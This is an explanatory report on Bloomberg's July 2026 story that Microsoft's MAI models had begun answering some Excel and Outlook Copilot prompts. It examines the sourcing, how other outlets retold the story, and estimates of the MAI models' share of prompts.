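# Bloomberg's July 2026 report that Microsoft's own AI models were answering Excel and Outlook prompts

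## What are Copilot, the MAI models and Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic?

On 7 July 2026 Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft was using its own AI models to answer some requests in Excel, its spreadsheet program, and Outlook, its email program. Microsoft had previously relied more heavily on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for this work. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in both programs, ran almost entirely on OpenAI's models until September 2025, when Microsoft began to add Claude. In June 2026 Microsoft's AI division launched seven new models under the name MAI.

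### Copilot in Excel and Outlook

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Excel, Outlook, Word, PowerPoint and Teams. A user types a request in ordinary language, and Copilot replies or makes the change in the open file. Employers buy a licence, called a seat, for each user. Microsoft (2026) said on an earnings call on 29 April 2026 that Copilot had more than 20 million paid seats. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's service for writing software, is a separate product, though one of the new MAI models started there.

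For Excel, Microsoft's *Vibe working* (2025) suggests asking Copilot to "build a loan calculator that computes monthly payments" from the loan amount, interest rate and term, with a schedule of the remaining balance. To do this, Copilot has to choose formulas, put them in the right cells, check the results and fix any errors. Microsoft calls this Agent Mode. It released a preview for Excel in September 2025 and made Agent Mode the default in Excel, Word and PowerPoint in April 2026.

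Outlook requests mostly involve reading and writing. ChannelNews, in *Microsoft To Partner With Anthropic*, lists drafting text and managing email among the uses of Office's AI features. A user might ask Copilot to summarise a long email thread and draft a reply that proposes a new meeting date.

A prompt is a request that a user, or a software feature acting for a user, sends to an AI model. Clicking a "summarise" button sends a prompt even though the user has typed nothing. Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. Suppliers count and price AI use in tokens. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), 256,000 tokens is enough for a 600-page document, which works out at about 430 tokens a page. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it takes computing power every time. A prompt that involves a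 large workbook can therefore cost far more than one that involves a two-line email.

Routing means deciding which of several models will answer each request. In some parts of Copilot the user can choose a model from a menu; in Auto mode Microsoft's software chooses. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the April call that Copilot's chat window now gave users several models by default, with "intelligent auto routing". He did not say the same of Excel or Outlook. David Berry, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, found that even where customers can select Claude, it is not always clear which model a given feature uses (Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*). Where its own software picks the model, Microsoft can move work from one supplier to another without the customer doing anything, and often without the customer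 being able to tell.

### The agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI dates to 2019, when their partnership began with a $1 billion investment, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Copilot used OpenAI's models when it launched in the Office programs. In September 2025, McKay wrote in *Microsoft is Bringing Anthropic's Claude to Office 365 Copilot* that those models had powered it almost entirely for two years.

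Microsoft was unlikely to be able to replace OpenAI's models with its own. Its deal with OpenAI at the time barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a broad range of work, and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*. Microsoft still built smaller language models in those years, as well as image and voice systems, according to Axios in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

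A new agreement changed this on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the same summary of its terms, and a few of them bear directly on what Microsoft may put inside Excel:

- Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any models that come after AGI.
- Microsoft may pursue AGI on its own or with other companies.
- If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI before OpenAI has declared it, limits on computing power apply. The companies describe those limits as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day.

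The limits in the last term probably had little effect on the MAI models of 2026. They apply only to work that uses OpenAI's intellectual property, and Microsoft says it trained its new reasoning model from scratch, without distillation (training one model on another's output). The 2025 deal also gave Microsoft a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, then worth about $135 billion, and left it free to build competing models.

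The two companies amended the agreement on 27 April 2026, ten weeks before Bloomberg's story. According to the text both released (OpenAI, 2026), the licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft will stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a cap.

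Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) ties Microsoft's payments to the OpenAI products it resells to its cloud customers, so the end of those payments does not necessarily reduce the cost of running Copilot. Neither company's statement gives a price for using an OpenAI model to answer a prompt in Excel.

So in July 2026 Microsoft's contracts allowed it to keep using OpenAI's models in Copilot for another six years, or to replace them wherever it had a better or cheaper model.

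### Why Microsoft added Claude

The first replacement for OpenAI's models came from another company, Anthropic. In September 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft would bring Anthropic's models into Office. People involved said that Claude did better at advanced tasks such as automating financial functions in Excel and making slides from a user's instructions, according to PYMNTS's summary of the report, *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Leans on AI From Anthropic Rather Than OpenAI* repeated the claim that Claude outperformed GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, in "subtle but important ways".

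Microsoft (2025) gave a blander public explanation in its announcement of 24 September, which spoke of giving customers the best AI from across the industry and stressed that OpenAI's latest models would continue to power Copilot. Claude became an option in Researcher, which compiles long reports from the web and a user's own files, and in Copilot Studio, where companies build custom agents, meaning AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Anthropic's *Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists the same two products.

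Neither of those is Excel or Outlook. Five days later, Microsoft began using Claude to produce PowerPoint decks and Word documents from a chat, through a feature called Office Agent, while Agent Mode in Excel ran on OpenAI's reasoning models. By November, a customer notice from Microsoft (2025) listed Claude as an option for building workbooks in Excel as well.

Berry's account, updated on 12 June 2026, describes which models Copilot used shortly before Bloomberg's report. Users could select Opus, Anthropic's line of large models, for editing in Excel and PowerPoint. Claude was the default in Copilot Cowork, which takes on longer tasks, and in the AI features of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. OpenAI's GPT models remained the default elsewhere. Since January, Microsoft had switched Claude on for business customers unless they opted out, except in the UK, the EU and the countries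 of the European Free Trade Association, where customers had to turn it on themselves. Berry thinks Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI as well as to offer a choice.

The evidence for Outlook is weaker. PYMNTS lists it among the programs in which Microsoft planned in 2025 to blend the two companies' models, but that plan does not show how many Outlook prompts Claude went on to answer.

Microsoft had to pay Amazon, whose cloud ran the model, to use Claude, but it could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost, TechRepublic reported. "No extra cost" presumably refers to fees, since Microsoft still had to supply the chips and electricity. Copilot customers paid $30 per user per month with or without Claude, according to TechRepublic, and Berry confirms that Claude was still part of the ordinary licence in June 2026. Because the price was flat, each prompt sent to Claude reduced Microsoft's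 margin.

### Suleyman's group and the June 2026 launch

The MAI models come from Microsoft AI, the division Mustafa Suleyman runs. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and later the start-up Inflection AI (Fortune, 2025). He joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI products. In November 2025, days after the new OpenAI agreement, he announced a team to work on "superintelligence". He later told The Verge that the agreement freed Microsoft to do that work independently while it kept "buying and licensing" OpenAI's models (*Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*).

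Microsoft (2025) was already praising the division's MAI text, voice and image models on its October 2025 earnings call. On the April 2026 call, months before Bloomberg's report, Nadella told investors that the models would set Microsoft's copilots apart and "reduce COGS" (cost of goods sold, here the cost of delivering the service). He added that Microsoft was also adapting OpenAI's technology to bring that cost down.

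Suleyman presented the new family on 2 June 2026 at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers. Some of the seven models are variants of the same base, as Windows Central noted in *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* (2026). *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) lists five distinct models, for reasoning, coding, images, transcription and speech, plus faster "Flash" versions of the image and speech models. The Flash version of the speech model was still "coming soon". Only MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash answer written requests with text, so only those two were plausible starting points for work on a spreadsheet formula or an email.

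A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Both models use a mixture of experts, a design that divides part of the network into many small sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. MAI-Thinking-1 sends each token through 8 of 512, according to Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The whole model has to be in memory, but the amount of computation for each token depends mainly on the active parameters, the ones that token passes through.

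| | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Code-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | about 35 billion | 5 billion |
| Total parameters | about 1 trillion | 137 billion |
| Purpose | Reasoning, mathematics and software engineering | Fast, cheap coding help in GitHub Copilot |
| Claude models in Microsoft's comparisons | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
| Availability in June 2026 | Private preview | Live in GitHub Copilot |

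MAI-Code-1-Flash has a seventh of MAI-Thinking-1's active parameters, so it needs very roughly a seventh of the computation per token. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), the smaller model started from a checkpoint, or saved state, of MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft then trained it inside the GitHub Copilot harness, the software that gives a model tools, context and instructions and carries out its actions. Microsoft first offered MAI-Code-1-Flash to about a tenth of GitHub Copilot's individual users. GitHub had opened it to business customers by 26 June, according to *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise* (2026), while MAI-Thinking-1 was available that month only to customers in a private preview.

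### Which model did Microsoft compare with Opus 4.6?

Press accounts of the July story disagree about which MAI model Microsoft compared with Opus 4.6. In its own documents, Microsoft makes the comparison for MAI-Thinking-1. Enterprise DNA (2026), for example, mistakenly wrote that Microsoft had positioned MAI-Code-1-Flash against Opus 4.6 at a lower cost.

In the keynote, which Microsoft AI published as *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Suleyman put MAI-Thinking-1 "right alongside Opus 4.6" on SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models solve problems in real software projects. According to a page on Microsoft's Azure AI site, MAI-Thinking-1 matches Opus 4.6 on the same test "at substantially lower cost". The tables in MAI-Code-1-Flash's model card compare it only with Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), also from Microsoft AI,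 does the same.

The scores may have added to the confusion, because the small model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, also came close to Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. Microsoft reported 52.8% for MAI-Thinking-1 and 51.2% for MAI-Code-1-Flash, against 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 35.2% for Haiku 4.5. But the tests were run too differently for gaps of a point or two to mean much. Microsoft ran MAI-Code-1-Flash in the full GitHub Copilot harness and MAI-Thinking-1 in a bare loop with two simple tools, and it took the Opus score from Anthropic's published results.

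Even MAI-Thinking-1 matches Opus 4.6 on only some tests. According to Microsoft AI's technical report, it scored 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 65.4% for Opus. On SWE-Bench Verified, an older set of software problems, it scored 73.5% against 80.8%. The team itself says of the benchmarks that the model "does not lead the field". Microsoft also had professional raters compare the two models' answers side by side on 1,276 tasks, including writing, summarising and extracting information, which are closer to office work than coding is. The raters preferred Opus in 52% of cases and MAI-Thinking-1 in 43%, with the rest tied. Microsoft left out tasks that required outside tools, so the comparison did not test editing a workbook.

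At Build, Microsoft said that an MAI model with further training for Excel was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* later named MAI-Code-1-Flash as that model's starting point. The figures from the Opus 4.6 comparison are therefore for a larger MAI model than the one Microsoft trained for Excel.

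## What did Bloomberg report, and how did other outlets retell it?

The version of Bloomberg's story in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic with own AI in some apps*, has only seven paragraphs. Nearly everything new is in the only two sentences that cite the anonymous person. The rest is background, most of it already public, and a few judgements by the reporter, whom Office Watch's *Microsoft quietly swaps the AI inside Excel and Outlook* identifies as Brody Ford.

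### What each claim rests on

| Claim in Bloomberg's story | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| MAI models complete tens of thousands of Excel and Outlook prompts a week | The anonymous person |
| Excel and Outlook used to rely more heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic | The anonymous person |
| MAI models account for a small share of overall AI use | Bloomberg gives no source |
| Nobody had reported the scale of this use before | Bloomberg's own statement about earlier coverage |
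| Microsoft is making progress towards competitive, cheaper models | The reporter's judgement |
| Microsoft wants to spend less on Anthropic | Suleyman, on the record, in June 2026 |
| Microsoft gets OpenAI's technology at a discount, for now | Bloomberg gives no source |
| One MAI model matches Opus 4.6 at coding for less money | Microsoft's public claim at Build |
| GitHub Copilot offers MAI models, and Teams will soon use one for transcription | Public information and a statement by Suleyman |
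| Microsoft declined to comment | Bloomberg's own enquiry |

"Tens of thousands" could mean from about 20,000 to just under 100,000. Bloomberg did not say whether the person had read the figure in a document, seen it on an internal dashboard or estimated it. Even the top of the range looks small compared with Copilot's 20 million paid seats.

The claim about the past is even vaguer. The person said that the two programs had "relied more heavily" on OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a comparison without numbers. It would be true if the outside models' share of prompts had dropped from 100% to 99.9%, or if Microsoft had been using a few MAI models in Office for some time. The direction does fit what Berry found in June, when OpenAI's models were still the default in most of Copilot and Excel users could select Claude.

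Bloomberg granted its source anonymity "to discuss an internal matter". That suggests someone who works at Microsoft or closely with it, but Bloomberg described the person only as "familiar with the work", without giving a job, team or employer. Someone on Suleyman's side of the company might want to advertise the models' progress, but a few tens of thousands of prompts a week is a modest figure, and someone trying to impress investors could have chosen a better number or left it out.

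The "small share of overall AI usage" has no attribution. It may have come from the same person, or Ford may have worked it out from the size of Microsoft's business. It is unclear what "overall" covers. If it means all of Microsoft's AI use, including GitHub Copilot and the company's own engineers, we can't tell from it how much of the work MAI models were doing in Excel and Outlook. If it means Excel and Outlook alone, MAI models were answering only a small part of the prompts there, though possibly a large part of the prompts in one minor feature.

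The evidence in Bloomberg's story is not enough to support its claim that the move "shows" progress towards competitive models at lower cost. A count of prompts shows that Microsoft was willing to let its models answer them, but not how good the answers were or what they cost.

Bloomberg claimed only that nobody had reported the *scale* of MAI use in Microsoft's workplace products. Its use in Excel had already been reported in June. Five weeks before Bloomberg's story, Suleyman had written publicly about an "MAI tuned model for Excel". The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat*, on the same launch, reported that some Excel Copilot prompts were already using the tuned model. The July story added a number and the use in Outlook, which Suleyman's post does not mention.

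The cost motive is the best sourced, because an executive gave it under his own name. In June Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft paid Anthropic "a lot of money" and aimed to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays* quoted the interview at the time, and Bloomberg used the remark again in July. The remark shows what Suleyman wanted but not why Microsoft moved these particular prompts, and he was talking about Anthropic, while the July story also concerns OpenAI's models. It is still reasonable to infer that cost was a motive.

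Bloomberg wrote that "the clock is ticking" on Microsoft's OpenAI discount, but didn't say when it ends. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, so if the discount lasts as long as the licence, it has about six years left.

Microsoft's refusal to comment is weak evidence for or against the report. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Quietly Shifts Thousands of Office Prompts to In-House AI* says the company also declined the outlet's own request for comment. Microsoft did respond to an earlier leak in March 2025, when an unnamed person described its work on MAI models. A spokesperson said then that the company was using "a mix of models" from OpenAI, its own division and open-source projects, according to Fortune's *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI's* (2025). That reply neither confirmed nor denied the details, so a similar one in July 2026 would have added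 little.

### What Bloomberg left out

Bloomberg's story lacks several facts that a reader would need in order to judge how much had changed:

- **The model.** Bloomberg did not identify the MAI model that was answering the prompts. It mentioned a model that Microsoft compares with Opus 4.6, and a reader could easily assume that this one was at work in Excel. Microsoft had in fact tuned a smaller model for Excel.
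- **The tasks.** Writing a formula, building a whole workbook and summarising an email differ greatly in difficulty and in cost. The story names none of them.
- **The split between Excel and Outlook.** If the total was 50,000, Outlook's part could have been 25,000 or 500. A later post by Microsoft AI describes a model live in Excel but lists Outlook among the products to which the team was still extending its approach.
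- **The total number of prompts.** Without it nobody can turn the weekly figure into a share.
- **Whether this was a test.** Companies often try a new model on their own staff, or on a small random group of customers, before they commit to it. Bloomberg's phrase "starting to replace" suggests something more settled, but the story does not describe who was sending the prompts.
- **Quality and savings.** There is no error rate, no user rating, no cost per prompt and no total saving.

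Bloomberg also did not specify which supplier's models had previously handled the prompts. Suleyman's quotation is about Anthropic, but OpenAI's models were the default in most of Copilot, and his June post compared the Excel model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If the prompts moved to the MAI model had mostly been handled by the default, then most of them probably came from OpenAI, whose technology Microsoft already got at a discount. The change would then have done little to reduce the Anthropic bill that Suleyman complained about.

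There is also no exact start date for the use of Microsoft's models. Office Watch wrote that the engine behind Excel and Outlook "may have changed in the last few weeks". The Stack's account puts the Excel use at least as far back as early June. Bloomberg didn't say when the Outlook use began.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Other outlets began publishing their own versions within hours, and many of their errors concern details that Bloomberg had left out. Bloomberg gave a reason for the change but did not specify the task or the model, which writers also needed to explain it.

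#### Data residency

Stan (2026) wrote in The Next Web article *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that Microsoft was using MAI models "where cost or data residency favours them", and credited this to Bloomberg. Data residency means keeping a customer's data in a particular country or region. Bloomberg's text, as The Star carried it, mentions cost but not data residency.

Newspapers can trim agency stories, but The Star probably didn't cut a line about data residency from Bloomberg's. *微软自研AI模型MAI开始接手Office应用 逐步替代OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese version by the technology site IT Home published on 凤凰网, follows Bloomberg almost paragraph by paragraph and doesn't mention data residency either. None of the other retellings discussed here gives data residency as Bloomberg's explanation.

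Data residency could have been a motive for Microsoft, but nobody has produced evidence that it determined where these prompts went. According to a Microsoft help page, Anthropic's models, including those in Excel's Agent Mode, fall outside the EU Data Boundary, the company's commitment to keep European customers' data in the region. A model that Microsoft runs itself could avoid that problem. However, the exclusion on that page applies to Anthropic's models, so it gives no reason to replace OpenAI's. Microsoft also offered Anthropic's models in Europe despite the exclusion. According to another of its help pages, the setting for those models inside the Office apps was on by default for European customers who joined after 25 March 2026.

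Stan also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "still handle most production traffic inside Copilot", and Office Watch made the same point in similar words. This is a fair inference from Bloomberg's "small share", but Bloomberg reported nothing that specific.

#### "Ditching" and "phasing out"

Bloomberg wrote in its opening sentence that Microsoft was "starting to replace" its partners' models, and the headline in The Star limited this to "some apps". Other outlets ran stronger headlines. The clearest example is SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI’s and Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), followed closely by The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Reportedly Transitioning to In-House AI Models* is milder but also implies a change with a known endpoint.

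All three outlets said further down that MAI use was still small, so the false impression comes mostly from the headlines. But "ditching" is wrong, because Office Watch's picture of the Excel menu shows that two Claude models and a GPT model are still available.

SiliconANGLE also changed the sourcing. It attributed to the anonymous person the claim that Microsoft was increasingly worried about the price of top models. In Bloomberg's published text, that person discusses the number of prompts and the earlier reliance on partners, but not price as a motive. The worry about price comes from Ford's summary and from Suleyman.

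Aragon Research's *Microsoft Deploys MAI Models To Cut Copilot Costs* strayed furthest from Bloomberg's report. The analyst firm wrote that Microsoft had shifted "a significant portion of its core office workflows" to its own models, which contradicts the small share Bloomberg reported. It also wrote that Excel and Outlook had previously relied "almost exclusively" on outside models. That may well be true, given Copilot's history with OpenAI, but it is not what Bloomberg's source said.

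#### Word in place of Outlook

On the Ukrainian site Gagadget, Стецюк's article *Microsoft почала використовувати власні ШІ-моделі для обробки частини запитів* credited Bloomberg with a report about Word and Excel, but Bloomberg's text does not mention Word. The web addresses of the site's German, French, Spanish, Polish and Russian editions also have Word and Excel, while the address of the English edition correctly has Excel and Outlook. The error was probably made once and then translated, so its appearance in six languages does not make the claim better supported.

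#### Weekly, daily, monthly

*Microsoft Cuts OpenAI and Anthropic Spend* (Shah, 2026) gave three different rates: "thousands" of prompts a month in the opening summary, "tens of thousands" a day in a list of key points, and "tens of thousands" a week in the main text. Only the weekly rate matches Bloomberg's. If "tens of thousands" means 50,000 and "thousands" means 5,000, the daily rate equals 350,000 prompts a week and the monthly rate about 1,150, a roughly 300-fold difference.

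Shah named Microsoft Investor Relations as the source of the figure, but it came from the anonymous person Bloomberg cited, and Microsoft would not discuss it. Shah's article also has a diagram of a routing layer that sends routine work, such as formatting a table or drafting a brief reply, to MAI models and difficult requests to OpenAI. Microsoft may use such a system, but Shah gives no evidence of one and Bloomberg did not describe one. The source line and technical figures make the article's guesses look like reporting.

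#### Smaller changes

Some outlets changed the meaning by altering only a word or two. PYMNTS attributed the story to "unnamed sources", although Bloomberg cited one person. In *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook*, Sunil (2026) dropped "more heavily" and wrote that Microsoft "had previously relied on" OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which makes a partial reliance sound complete. Sunil also ended by describing Microsoft and OpenAI's negotiations over OpenAI's restructuring as though they were under way in July 2026, but the two companies had settled those questions the previous October.

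Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* added that Microsoft was using its models for "selected tasks", which is very likely right but was not in Bloomberg's report. The outlet also named MAI-Code-1 as the model in the Opus 4.6 comparison, the same mistake Enterprise DNA made. SiliconANGLE correctly named MAI-Thinking-1 but wrongly wrote that it had matched Opus 4.6's coding in blind tests. Microsoft based its claim to match Opus on coding benchmark scores, and the blind comparison in Suleyman's post was with a different Claude model, Sonnet 4.6.

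### Which additions have a source of their own?

A few outlets did some reporting of their own. PYMNTS asked Microsoft for comment, but the request did not produce a second source. Office Watch checked Excel's model menu and found GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Auto, which was the default, but no MAI model. It concluded that Microsoft was quietly using its own model under Auto.

That reading is plausible. If users cannot pick an MAI model by name, Auto is the obvious way for them to get one, though they could also get one through buttons and other features without a model menu. But Office Watch did not observe an MAI model answering a prompt, and its picture of the menu is from Excel only. The picture shows that customers could avoid MAI in that part of Excel by choosing a named model. It does not show whether Auto ever chose MAI, or how often.

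The Decoder added Microsoft's own benchmark results to argue that customers might get weaker AI for the same price. In those results, MAI-Thinking-1 trailed the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic by a wide margin and scored close to DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model. Their relevance to Excel is doubtful because Excel used a different model. The Decoder also wrote that Suleyman had "openly acknowledged this plan", and quoted his remark about the cost of Anthropic. Suleyman had acknowledged a plan to save money, but the prediction of lower quality was The Decoder's own.

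Thurrott reported that PowerPoint was already using an MAI image model, which Microsoft had announced at Build. That makes the move into Excel and Outlook look like part of a wider programme. SiliconANGLE added the public per-token prices that AI companies charge.

SiliconANGLE wrote that Copilot handles "many millions" of prompts a week, and a day later Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* (2026) put it at "millions". Neither outlet gave a source. The claim is probably correct, given Copilot's 20 million paid seats, but Bloomberg gave no such figure, and a reader could easily take it for part of Bloomberg's reporting.

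Channel Insider and SiliconANGLE also listed the same four companies that were trying to cut their AI bills: Amazon, Accenture, Meta and Uber. Channel Insider and Стецюк credited the list to TechCrunch, while SiliconANGLE named no source. Outlets evidently drew on one another, or on the same few articles, for the context as well as the main claim.

### Why many articles are still one source

By the evening of 8 July, the story had appeared in English, Chinese, Ukrainian and several other languages. All of these versions rely on the same person for the weekly figure, so if that person misread a dashboard or counted test traffic as customer traffic, they all repeat the error.

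A simple calculation shows why the number of articles does not make the account more credible. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and thinks Bloomberg's source would be four times as likely to give this account if it were true as if it were false. Bloomberg's report then raises the odds that the account is true to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second person, who had learned the facts separately, told another reporter the same thing and deserved equal trust, the odds would rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

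An article that only repeats Bloomberg has no such effect. Campus Technology had Bloomberg's story in front of it and would have written the same piece whether the anonymous person was right or wrong. Its article is equally likely in both cases, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. The same goes for the tenth retelling and the hundredth. (The numbers are only for illustration; nobody has measured how reliable this person is.)

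Office Watch was one of the few outlets to warn its readers that the core of the story came from one Bloomberg report and one anonymous insider. It advised them to read "replaces" as a description of where Microsoft was heading. It was still sure of that direction, with good reason, because Suleyman had publicly announced the aim a month earlier.

His statements and The Stack's report from the launch are separate evidence, because they came out before Bloomberg's story and did not rely on its anonymous source. They support the claim that Microsoft had an MAI model for Excel and had begun to use it. They do not give a weekly count or show any use in Outlook. On those two points, the coverage of 7 and 8 July relied only on Bloomberg's one unnamed source.

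## How large is "tens of thousands of prompts a week"?

Without a total for Excel and Outlook prompts, outsiders can only estimate the MAI models' share. The number of paid Copilot seats is a starting point. The April 2026 figure was more than 20 million, and Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million on its next earnings call, on 29 July. The July figure fits Bloomberg's story better because it covers the quarter that ended a week before the story came out.

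For the prompts, a round range of 10,000 to 100,000 a week is wide enough.

### Prompts per seat

Dividing the seats by the prompts gives the number of seats for each prompt that an MAI model answered in a week:

- 30,000,000 seats ÷ 100,000 prompts = 300 seats per prompt
- 30,000,000 seats ÷ 10,000 prompts = 3,000 seats per prompt

Staff at an employer with 3,000 seats would have sent an average of between one and ten prompts a week to an MAI model. Nearly all of them would have sent none in a month.

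Some of the 30 million seats were probably idle. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) notes that large deals tend to close in the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, when customers can get discounts, so many of the newest seats may have been only weeks old in early July. Using April's count of 20 million seats instead gives one prompt a week for every 200 to 2,000 seats.

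Older seats can go unused too. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from 2023 and 2024 in which 56 companies gave out licences at random. In an average week, 38% of the workers with a licence used Copilot. At about that rate, 30 million seats would mean 12 million weekly users, and one MAI prompt a week for every 120 to 1,200 of them. People use Copilot more now than they did then, so the true figure is probably between the two calculations.

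Microsoft researchers sampled about 310,000 Copilot Chat conversations a week in the summer of 2025 for one study, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That is at least three times the number of prompts that MAI models were reportedly answering each week a year later.

### The share of prompts

If each paid seat accounted for five prompts a week across Excel and Outlook, the total would be 30 million × 5, or 150 million prompts a week, and the MAI models would have answered between 0.007% and 0.07% of them. Five is an assumption rather than a published figure, and the table shows how the result changes with it.

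| Assumed prompts per seat per week | Total per week | MAI share at 10,000 | MAI share at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 150 million | 0.007% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 600 million | 0.002% | 0.02% |

The most useful published figure for prompts per user comes from the UK Department for Business and Trade, which tried out 1,000 Copilot licences in late 2024. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that users averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or about 5.7 in a five-day week, across all programs. Staff also kept diaries of their Copilot use, and 26% of the uses they recorded were writing emails, summarising written messages or analysing data. Those categories match Outlook and Excel only loosely, but 26% of 5.7 gives about 1.5 prompts per user a week in the two programs.

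Microsoft said on the July 2026 call that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. Doubling the British figure to account for that growth gives about three prompts per seat a week, or 90 million in total. MAI's share would then be 0.01% to 0.1%. Five prompts per seat a week may therefore be a little high, but MAI's share is tiny with either figure.

In fact, it is hard to get the share up to even 1%. That would require a total of no more than 10 million prompts a week, or one per seat every three weeks. In the British pilot, around 10% to 15% of licence holders used Copilot in Outlook on a typical day. If only 10% of 30 million seats did the same, Outlook alone would receive at least 15 million prompts in a working week. (About 70% of the pilot's users had volunteered, so they may have been keener than most.)

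The share within Excel could be several times higher than the combined share. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the 2023–24 experiment, found that workers used Copilot less in Excel than in Teams, Outlook or Word. In the British diaries, data analysis made up 3.4% of uses. Applying that percentage to the doubled British figure gives roughly 12 million Excel prompts a week across 30 million seats. If every prompt in Bloomberg's count came from Excel, the MAI models would have been answering 0.1% to 0.8% of Excel prompts. This estimate is less certain than the others because Agent Mode, which did not exist in 2024, has probably made Copilot more popular in Excel.

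Microsoft publishes one very large usage figure, but it is a poor comparison. Its compliance software, Purview, logs Copilot "interactions", and the running total rose from 35 billion in April to more than 50 billion in July, or over a billion a week. Even 100,000 prompts a week would be less than 0.01% of that. But the total does not separate Excel and Outlook from Copilot's other uses, and Microsoft tells administrators that the audit log is not intended as a basis for usage reporting.

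The Purview figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. In January Microsoft reported 24 billion interactions for "this quarter", a figure that Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) called a "meaningless statistic". If 24 billion was one quarter's count, a running total of 35 billion in April leaves at most 11 billion for the next quarter, so use would have fallen by more than half while the number of seats was growing. The 24 billion may itself have been a running total.

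### Whose prompts, and which ones?

People without a paid seat also send prompts. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, notes that Microsoft's seat figure excludes consumer subscribers and business subscribers who use the basic Copilot Chat without a Copilot licence. Microsoft had nearly 95 million consumer subscribers in April, when it was making Agent Mode the default for them too. Office 365 for IT Pros puts the number of paid Microsoft 365 business seats at 464 million, and Copilot's 30 million seats are about 6.5% of that total. Microsoft did not start applying "fair use" limits to Copilot Chat users without a licence until November 2026, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*.

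If each consumer subscriber sent one prompt a week in Excel and Outlook, the weekly total in the main estimate would rise from 150 million to 245 million, and the MAI share would fall to between 0.004% and 0.04%.

Software can also send prompts without the user noticing. Microsoft's post *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (30 July 2026) describes Scout, an agent Microsoft designed to keep working in the background when the user's attention is elsewhere. If a background feature sent one prompt each working day to summarize a user's morning email, 2,000 to 20,000 users would be enough to account for Bloomberg's whole figure.

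Microsoft uses the word "prompt" in more than one sense. In the usage report it gives to customers' administrators, the "total prompts submitted" figure covers only Copilot Chat. It includes requests made through the Edit with Word feature but not those made through Edit with Excel. Clicking Outlook's "Summarize" button makes someone an active user but doesn't add to the total. Bloomberg's source may have been using a different definition, perhaps one from an engineering dashboard.

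### Prompts, model calls and tokens

A request for Copilot to build a loan calculator in Excel is one prompt, but the model may run many times to complete it, and each run is a model call. The model first plans the sheet. The harness then carries out a step and returns the result, and the model decides on the next step or corrects a mistake. Microsoft's July post describes such agents as planning, executing, testing and correcting their own work within one task.

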